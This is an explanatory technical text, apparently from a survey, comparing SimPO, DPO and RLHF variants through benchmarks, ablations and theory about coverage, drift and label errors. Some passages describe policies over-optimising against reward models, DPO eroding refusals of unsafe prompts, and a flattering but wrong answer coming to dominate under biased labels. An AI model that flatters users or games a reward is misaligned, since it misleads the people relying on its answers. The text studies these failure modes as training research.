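Meng and colleagues first compared SimPO with DPO in four settings. In the two Base settings, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on example conversations and then trained them on UltraFeedback pairs. In the two Instruct settings, they started from released chat versions of similar models. They generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with the chat model and used a reward model called PairRM to select the best and worst as a new training pair. They later repeated the Llama 3 Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, which they also used for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

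The SimPO paper relies mainly on two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, without correcting for length.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: start / DPO / SimPO | Arena-Hard: start / DPO / SimPO |
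|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4 / 15.1 / 21.5 | 1.3 / 10.4 / 16.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1 / 26.8 / 32.1 | 12.6 / 16.3 / 21.0 |
| Llama 3 Base | 6.2 / 18.2 / 22.0 | 3.3 / 15.9 / 23.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, PairRM labels | 26.0 / 40.3 / 44.7 | 22.3 / 32.6 / 33.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 26.0 / 48.2 / 53.7 | 22.3 / 35.2 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 51.1 / 67.8 / 72.4 | 40.8 / 58.9 / 59.1 |

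SimPO scored higher than DPO in every row. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was between 3.8 and 6.4 points. On Arena-Hard, its lead was at least 4.7 points in the first three rows but at most 1.3 in the last three. For Llama 3 Instruct with PairRM labels, the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard were 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO, so SimPO's lead there could be due to chance. All these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and SimPO's rank among preference methods can reverse with model size.

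SimPO's lead may partly reflect the biases of GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the responses on both benchmarks. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models, provide some reassurance, since SimPO training moved Gemma 2 9B from 36th place to 25th. But that comparison was with the original Gemma, not the DPO-trained version.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, ran both methods five times on each of three newer models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. SimPO's average score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that doesn't use a model as judge, was higher on all three, by 0.3, 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points. They mostly used default settings from the original papers, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much careful tuning would help either method.

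The choice of labeller mattered more than the choice of loss. On AlpacaEval 2, switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised DPO's score by 7.9 points, which is more than SimPO's lead over DPO in any row. With ArmoRM's labels, the two methods had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO's advantage there came entirely from the length correction, since its answers were about 11% shorter. No human labelled any of the training pairs, because UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system too.

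In the Instruct settings, the model generated the training answers itself, immediately before training. The answers were therefore on-policy at the first step, and Meng and colleagues describe this setup as closer to on-policy training. As a result, SimPO needed less protection against unfamiliar data than it would with a dataset written by other models. The two Base settings are the better test of SimPO on other models' answers.

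The team tuned every method, but the grids differed in size. The listed values allow 48 combinations of β, γ and learning rate for SimPO and 12 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's results vary considerably with its settings, so the difference in grid size could account for some of the gap.

Meng and colleagues left a comparison with PPO to future work, so their results show at most that SimPO was a better offline method than DPO on these benchmarks.

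### What each change contributed

Removing the length normalisation reduced SimPO's performance the most. In the Mistral Base setting, its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Across held-out answers, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation, compared with 0.34 for SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. Setting the margin to zero instead reduced the win rate to 16.8%. In the Mistral Instruct setting, removing the normalisation lowered the win rate by 13 points, while removing the margin lowered it by only 1.2.

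Meng and colleagues tested the same changes in DPO one at a time, keeping the reference policy. Length normalisation raised DPO's win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% in the Mistral Base setting, almost level with SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% in the Mistral Instruct setting. They attribute the difference to the data, since the Base dataset has a strong length bias while the Instruct pairs contain answers of similar length. On the Base data, most of SimPO's advantage therefore seems to come from handling length better, and little from removing the reference policy.

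Adding a fixed margin to DPO did not help in either setting. DPO already has a kind of margin, because its loss subtracts β times the reference policy's log-probability gap on each pair. SimPO replaces this margin, which varies from pair to pair, with a constant.

### What limits drift without a KL penalty

SimPO drops the KL penalty that DPO's loss is based on. A small learning rate, varied data and stopping early keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues trained for a single pass through the pairs, with learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. They also credit language models' tendency to retain earlier learning while training on new data.

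The SimPO paper measures the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy on held-out chosen answers, using Mistral Base and several values of β. It describes SimPO's divergence as "reasonably small". A larger β reduced the divergence for both methods, but more sharply for DPO. In this setting, a smaller β could give better AlpacaEval 2 scores despite the greater divergence. The measurement covers only answers from the dataset, so it can miss drift towards strange text in answers the policy itself writes.

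Users of the released Llama 3 model found signs of drift that the chat benchmarks had missed. They reported worse results on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU), and Meng and colleagues traced the problem to the learning rate:

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
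| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The version with the best chat score had lost 21 points in mathematics. Gemma 2 lost almost nothing at similar learning rates, so a learning rate that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. DPO can cause a similar loss. In a separate evaluation of the first Llama 3 Instruct models, the GSM8K score fell from 68.7 to 49.8 with DPO and to 50.7 with SimPO.

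Training length also matters. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) used SimPO to train the SimPO team's public fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with that team's settings. A reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's on 63% of prompts after about three quarters of a pass through the data, but on 34% after three times as much training.

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why someone has to decide when to stop training. In a simplified model with two possible answers and no label errors, no finite gap between the answers' log-probabilities minimises the SimPO or DPO loss, so training keeps widening the gap. The KL-penalised objective of PPO-based RLHF has an optimum, where the gap exceeds the reference policy's by the difference in rewards divided by β. Treating a small fraction of SimPO's labels as reversed also gives it an optimum. In real runs,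 the final gap shrank as that fraction grew, but it was 25 to 35 times larger than predicted.

Li and colleagues found that the missing reference policy does not explain all of this. They trained Llama 2 7B, without prior fine-tuning, on UltraFeedback with a loss that resembles SimPO's but has no margin and a much smaller β. The model collapsed into repeating a single token, and 99% of its samples were unusable. When they added a reference policy to the reward, 99% were still unusable.

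The proposed explanation for the collapse is how far each loss pushes the two answers apart before its gradient nearly vanishes. The gradient nearly vanished at a gap of about 42 in average log-probability per token for the loss that led to collapse, 2.4 for SimPO and 0.3 for ordinary DPO, which spreads its gap over all the tokens of an answer. Full-parameter SimPO from the same untuned model produced 80% unusable samples at three times the usual amount of training. DPO produced 1%, but that run trained only a small set of added weights. Most of these results come from one run each, and the SimPO paper never recommended starting from an untuned model. Still, including a reference policy in the reward does not seem to be enough to prevent collapse.

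*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds an explicit penalty back to SimPO. The penalty keeps the combined length-normalised probability of the chosen and rejected answers close to its value under the reference policy, so training needs that policy again. In the paper's experiments, the chosen answers kept about the same probability as under plain SimPO, while the probability of the rejected answers fell much further. The trade-off between chat quality and general ability also improved.

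### The same objective with online training

SimPO began as a practical proposal with no derivation like DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supplied one by starting from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(y) \big] + \alpha\, H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ \log \pi(y) \big]$$

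The entropy *H* is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers, and α sets the size of the bonus. The steps of the DPO derivation then give an optimal policy proportional to exp(*r*/α), and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y) + \alpha \log Z$$

The unknown *Z* cancels when two answers are compared, as it does in DPO, which leaves a loss on plain log-probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün then add the length normalisation and the margin, which do not come from the derivation, as practical corrections.

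This is the RLHF objective with a reference policy that gives every string of tokens the same probability. The entropy term pulls the trained model towards random text, whereas an ordinary reference policy pulls it towards sensible text.

To see whether that matters, Çağatan and Akgün optimised the objective online. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task, using a separate reward model and RLOO, a policy-gradient method without a value model. Some runs used the usual KL penalty and others a length-normalised entropy bonus. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

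Training was stable at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ with the KL penalty, but with the entropy bonus the same rate quickly led to over-optimisation, in which further training against the reward model makes the answers worse. Lowering the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁷ fixed the problem in the smallest and largest models. The entropy bonus doesn't explain this improvement, at least in the smallest model, which did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with every bonus tried, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never did better than it had before this stage.

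Çağatan and Akgün propose that the entropy bonus does not pull the policy back toward the reference policy. For example, if a garbled 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −6 per token under the policy and −8 under the reference policy, a KL coefficient of 0.05 subtracts 5 from its reward because the policy has made the answer far more likely. An entropy coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.6, and would add more if the answer were less probable. Tighter clipping did not help the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Reversing the sign of the bonus stabilised the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but no version of the bonus worked reliably at 2.8 billion parameters.

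These were single runs on one task with older models, and the odd result for the middle size could be partly chance. The runs also used a reward model and a policy gradient to optimize SimPO's underlying objective, rather than applying SimPO's own loss to freshly sampled pairs. The result suggests that removing the KL penalty from online training can be risky, but it doesn't show how well an online version of SimPO would do.

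Offline, SimPO compares only answers already in the dataset, and its fixed margin partly replaces the reference policy. When Çağatan and Akgün measured the reference policy's log-probability gaps during a DPO run, the batch averages stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could roughly replace them. These features give only limited protection against over-optimisation. On the same summarisation task, offline SimPO over-optimised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a rate known to suit DPO. This happened with every margin they tried, and larger margins made it worse. SimPO performed well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

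## What theory says about learning from a fixed set of comparisons

PPO-based RLHF and DPO share an optimum only under conditions that finite data cannot meet. Real preference datasets compare only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so many policies fit the labels equally well. The policy a developer gets depends on the method, the network and how training proceeds.

### Policies that fit the pairs equally well

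Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO can find from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise this loss. The theorem assumes that PPO solves the KL-penalised objective exactly, using a reward model that fits the comparison pairs as closely as possible.

The claim about PPO's policies follows from the DPO derivation. The optimal policy's implicit reward predicts the labels exactly as the reward model does, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is as low as it can be.

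To show that the reverse fails, Xu and colleagues use one prompt with three possible answers and a single pair, which prefers the first answer to the second:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If *a* and *b* are the policy's probabilities for the first two answers, the DPO loss is log(1 + (*b*/*a*)^β). The loss is zero whenever *b* is zero, however small *a* is, so DPO may give the third answer a probability of 0.9 even though it appears in no comparison. PPO's policy can't do this, because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, and the third answer's reference probability is zero.

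The example depends on that zero, which breaks DPO's assumption of full support. Suppose instead that the reference policy gives the third answer a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly, with β at 0.1. A reward model that scores the third answer just 0.84 above the first, and the second far below both, also leads PPO's objective to probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The single pair doesn't include the third answer, so it can't rule out such a reward model. In general, with full support and a reward model that can give any score, the two sets of policies are the same, because every policy that minimises the DPO loss is optimal for its own implicit reward.

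The theorem also describes which policies have the lowest loss, but doesn't show that training from the reference policy would reach the bad ones. Xu and colleagues tested whether it could in a toy problem with small networks, eight prompts, eight possible answers, and pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated uncovered answers too, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, restates the theorem and advises against DPO when the pairs cover the possible answers poorly.

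Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen answer in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer. For example, if the log-probability gap (chosen minus rejected) is −3 under the reference policy, the reward gap is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy's gap is −3 + 0.2/0.1 = −1, so it still favours the rejected answer. But with enough labels in the Bradley-Terry proportions, the DPO loss also has its minimum at −1, so the KL penalty causes this problem in both methods.

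Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a more general account of why the pairs leave so much open. They write each pair as a row of numbers with one column for every possible answer to every prompt. The row has 1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Stacking the rows gives a matrix *Q*, and the DPO loss depends on the policy only through

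$$Q\,(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Changing the log-probabilities by any *u* with *Qu* = 0 does not change the loss. These *u* form the null space of *Q*, which is very large because *Q* has far more columns than rows.

Their example again has three answers to one prompt, but with two contradictory labels: one person prefers the first answer to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. If the reference policy gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 achieve this, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, and the third answer's probability can get arbitrarily close to 1. The contradictory labels give the loss a finite minimum, but the problem can arise without them, because lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss on any pair unchanged. SimPO's loss has a similar problem,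 since it also depends only on a difference between the two answers' scores.

If a separate reward model is trained on the same pairs, its score for the third answer is just as unconstrained and depends on how the network generalises from other prompts and answers. But PPO then samples from the policy, so the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy has started to produce, including answers outside the dataset. In DPO, the unconstrained part of the implicit reward directly sets the policy's probabilities.

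Rafailov and colleagues tested for this failure in a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence from a single preference pair, then trained it on that pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC, another contrastive loss. All three methods made both sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it.

### Where the lost probability goes

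In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. Training lowers the loss as intended, but it also lowers the probability of the chosen answers. This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good answers, such as a rewording of the chosen one, but it can also shift to answers with the opposite meaning.

The simplest experiment used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. The team fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten randomly chosen prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99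 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it, so the answer kept its meaning.

The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the token whose score rises most may be unrelated or opposite in meaning.

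Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained on "Never", which matches the preference label, but "Yes" has gained on both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the hidden embeddings, the CHES score. If *H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

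$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test this, the team trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores varying between sets. Sets with higher scores always produced larger falls, and the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the falls.

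Displacement can damage safety training. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct generated two answers to each unsafe prompt, and refusals were labelled as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for a smaller model, Gemma 2B, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

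The labels can't explain much of the problem, because breaking the ties at random gave similar results. The data wasn't stale either, since the model had written both answers just before training. A method that keeps sampling could correct the problem, because the policy would begin to write harmful answers and the scorer could give them low scores.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented it, but improved refusal rates less. Human-labelled answers from a range of models caused no displacement, which suggests developers should choose pairs whose answers differ clearly.

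Falling probabilities are sometimes desirable. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), proved that DPO can correctly favour an excellent answer missing from the dataset while lowering the probability of every answer in it. For example, a policy might choose among three answers whose quality increases in equal steps, and be able to tilt its probabilities only towards the better or the worse end. It starts at one third for each answer and trains on a single pair, which prefers the middle answer to the worst. Training might move the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so that both answers in the pair become less likely and the best answer becomes more likely. This works because the features the network uses correspond to quality, whereas in the "No" and "Never" experiment the learned direction also favoured the wrong token. The 2024 experiments by Rafailov and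 colleagues are consistent with both outcomes, since answers first improved and then got worse as the chosen answers lost probability.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song and colleagues use coverage to state how much data each method needs. They assume that the reference policy wrote the answers in the dataset, and measure coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's:

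$$\max_{y} \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le C$$

Global coverage requires this bound to hold for every possible policy, so the reference policy must in effect give every answer a probability of at least 1/*C*. Partial coverage requires the bound to hold only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy.

Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference policy. Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is at most proportional to *C*√ε. PPO-based RLHF has a bound of the same form, but with *C* replaced by the constant for partial coverage, which is never larger and can be far smaller.

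When global coverage fails, DPO has no guarantee. The counterexample resembles the three-answer example of Xu and colleagues, but it does not require perfectly consistent labels or large errors in the implicit reward. Suppose the reference policy never writes the third answer, β is 0.1, and the implicit reward is only 0.01 too low for each of the other two. Their probabilities are then about 90.5% of what they should be, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. Since the reference policy gives that answer zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, and the objective that DPO is meant to maximise is minus infinity.

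RLHF avoids this failure because its reward model gives bounded scores. If all scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2*R*/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the bound is 20. The assumption is realistic because developers often clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. Song and colleagues note that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give the third answer an unlimited score.

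For a real language model, global coverage formally holds, but there are so many possible answers that *C* is too large for DPO's guarantee to be useful. RLHF's guarantee may not be much use either. If a policy has a KL divergence of 20 from the reference policy and gives an answer a probability of 0.5, Song and colleagues estimate that the answer can be up to about 10^17 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The results are better at explaining why a KL penalty on fresh samples helps than at predicting how well either method will do.

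*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) adds that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the bad policy in the counterexample.

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) as a remedy. It is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name. HyPO trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss, but also samples answers from the current policy and applies a KL penalty to them. These samples need no labels, so HyPO doesn't require a reward model or a value model, but it still has to generate text during training.

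On the Reddit summarisation task, with three runs per method, HyPO drifted less than DPO and won more often against human-written summaries:

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

When only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained, HyPO scored 30.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4 for DPO. HyPO's win rate on summarisation was still below published PPO results. Controlling drift with fresh samples therefore seems to explain some of PPO's advantage, and the learned reward model may explain some of the rest.

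Online DPO goes further by labelling the fresh answers. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) argues that the gap in coverage between DPO and RLHF then vanishes as the number of samples grows. But if a reward model supplies the labels, online DPO inherits that model's errors on unfamiliar answers, as PPO does.

### Why a reward model can help when it has seen the same pairs

Online training with a reward model should have no advantage in information, since it uses no new human judgments and the reward model can only lose information from the pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on the value of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning, proves a formal version of this. RLHF and DPO have the same solutions, however poor the coverage, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, the policy network can represent the best-fitting policies, and optimisation is exact. This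 is consistent with the result from Song and colleagues, who bound the reward model's scores but leave DPO's implicit reward unbounded, so their two methods can express different rewards.

The paper then tests the theorem on the Reddit summarisation task, with Pythia models. Both arms use the same starting model, preference pairs, DPO loss, settings and number of steps. In the offline arm, the model trains on the original pairs. In the online arm, the starting model writes 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair. This is closer to one round of iterative DPO than to fully online training. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries, and the win rates are averages over three runs:

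| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model beat offline DPO by about six points at both sizes, with no new human labels, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in practice. Further experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* provide evidence that several explanations are not enough on their own, including better regularisation, easier optimisation and the wider range of data a reward model can train on.

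The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to learn complicated ones. A limited number of pairs can therefore be enough for a reward model to learn a good, simple rule for judging summaries. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO uses the same data to search among all policies.

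Some results suggest that a small network is enough to judge summaries, while writing them benefits from a large one. When a Pythia 6.9B model generated up to 25 summaries and a reward model picked the best, a 1.4B reward model did about as well as a 6.9B one. When a 1.4B model generated the summaries, a larger reward model brought no visible gain.

The explanation also predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. On two-word summaries, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. In another test, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary withheld from the model. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write a high-scoring summary by copying it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and the score after the online round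 was 0.352.

Both predictions held, but neither test isolates the proposed cause. Two-word summaries leave little room for any improvement. A reward model without access to the reference text can hardly learn to predict overlap with it, so its rankings would be of little use regardless of what causes the advantage in other settings.

Razin and colleagues (2025) challenge the related idea that an implicit reward ranks answers poorly because its network must also learn to write good ones. They trained Pythia 1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the policy it was computed from never wrote a correct route.

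They also proved that this is possible in general. A policy can score correct answers higher than incorrect ones by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the factor is 148. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer less than once in six million attempts.

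This undercuts the simplest version of the argument about judging and writing. It doesn't settle whether a simple reward rule helps narrow the search for a policy, and it doesn't affect the finding that reward models often learn more from the same pairs. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend heavily on the particular tokens of an answer. If so, online training would also have an advantage on summaries, where good answers vary in wording.

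### When each method wins

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask which method does better when a network cannot represent the true reward or the optimal policy. They first assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation:

| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
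| The true reward, but not the optimal policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better; online DPO may not close the gap |
| The optimal policy, but not the true reward | DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better |
| Neither, with both networks equally expressive | RLHF and DPO do equally well; online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with one network more expressive | Either can win |

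Gopalan and colleagues give an example of a policy that is too limited. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable number θ, which makes their probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At the starting value θ = 0, each answer has probability one third and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the labeled comparisons are between the first answer and the third. DPO has to raise θ to fit them, and with β = 2, θ settles near 0.5. The probability of the second answer, which is the best, drops to 0.19, and the average reward drops to 1.88. With an accurate reward model, RLHF would lower θ instead.

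DPO fails in this example even with unlimited, correct labels and a reference policy that covers every answer equally, so it can fail for reasons other than poor coverage. A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, and it is unknown how often the same problem arises in models of that size.

The advantage of online DPO in the table depends on access to new labels. Shi and colleagues let it obtain labels for its new answers that follow the true preferences, while RLHF's reward model is trained only on answers from the reference policy. The result therefore supports collecting new judgments during training, but it does not cover online DPO with a reward model trained on the old pairs.

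With limited labels, their analysis favours RLHF. A reward model needs to score only finished answers, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so DPO must also learn how promising each partial answer is. That depends on the reward and on how the reference policy would continue, and it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task with *n* labelled pairs, in which only *k* of *d* features affect the part of the reward to be learned. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the error is at most

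$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}} \;\text{ for the reward model,} \qquad \text{and at least } \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

With 10,000 pairs and 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, the formulas give about 0.1 for the reward model and 1 for DPO. DPO's figure falls faster with more data, however, and beyond roughly a million pairs the formulas no longer show an advantage for the reward model. The result also relies on a training penalty, not included in standard reward-model training, that pushes the reward model to use few features.

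Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and used another model to supply the true rewards. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they weakened the reward model. When they trained on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models had the advantage over DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank.

It is hard to know which row of the table describes a given training run. Shi and colleagues think policies are more likely to fall short than reward models of the same size, because policies have more to learn. But developers often use a smaller reward model, as OpenAI did when it trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Shi and colleagues also cite the sentiment experiment in the original DPO paper as a case where a weak reward model limited PPO's performance.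 However, DPO also outperformed PPO in that experiment when PPO trained on the true reward.

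## How a supervisor's errors reach the model in theory

Gaps in the preference data can mislead a policy even when every label is right. Supervisors also make mistakes, and these can reach the policy by four routes:

| Route | What happens | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the labels | The supervisor prefers the worse answer, and training fits that preference | All |
| Errors found by sampling | The policy writes an answer that the scorer overrates, and training makes such answers more common | PPO-based RLHF and online DPO; iterative DPO to a lesser degree |
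| Weight on answers absent from the data | Fitting the pairs moves probability to answers that nobody compared | Chiefly DPO and SimPO |
| Errors carried between rounds | A policy that has absorbed one round's errors becomes the starting point for the next | Iterative DPO |

### Errors already in the labels

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one flattering but wrong and the other correct, and the supervisor prefers the flattering one 70% of the time. (The numbers are illustrative.) The Bradley-Terry model turns this preference into a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/β), so it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by

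$$\exp(0.85/\beta) = (0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$$

This factor is about 4,800 at a β of 0.1 and 2.3 at a β of 1. If the reference policy gives the flattering answer 1% of the time, the optimal policy gives it 98% of the time at a β of 0.1 and 2.3% of the time at a β of 1. With enough labels in these proportions, PPO and DPO produce the same result, provided PPO's reward model keeps the Bradley-Terry scale.

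SimPO has a different optimum. Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long, β is 2 and γ is 0.5, and training can set their probabilities freely. If *g* is the flattering answer's lead in average log-probability per token, the expected loss is

$$-0.7 \log \sigma(2g - 0.5) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-2g - 0.5)$$

The minimum is at *g* ≈ 0.55 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token. Over 100 tokens, the lead is about 55 nats, which makes the flattering answer roughly 5 × 10²³ times as likely as the correct one. The reference policy doesn't appear in the formula, so this holds however unlikely the flattering answer was initially.

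More labels from the same supervisor would only measure the 70% more precisely. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove that labels cannot separate a bias that all labellers share from real quality. If the reward for some trait rises by any amount and every labeller's bias towards it falls by the same amount, the probability of every label stays the same. Comparing labellers can show which of them is more biased, but not how biased they are as a group. This limit comes from the labels, so it also applies to a separate reward model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained models with PPO and DPO on the same skewed preferences, and both methods raised the share of answers with an unwanted trait from 19% to nearly 100%.

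A limited policy may also miss the shared optimum because of which answers the supervisor compares. In a three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, DPO went wrong when some pairs were compared more often than others, but ten comparisons of each pair were enough for it to improve the policy.

### Why real runs stop short

Real runs make a limited number of small updates, and the push towards the flattering answer weakens as the policy approaches the optimum. In the DPO example, 70% of labels favour flattery and 30% oppose it, which gives an initial net weight of 0.20 towards flattery. By the time the implicit reward gap is halfway to its optimum of 0.85, the net weight has fallen to about 0.10. The same network also handles every prompt, so updates from other pairs can counteract the shift towards flattery. PPO, in addition, cannot reinforce an answer until the policy generates it.

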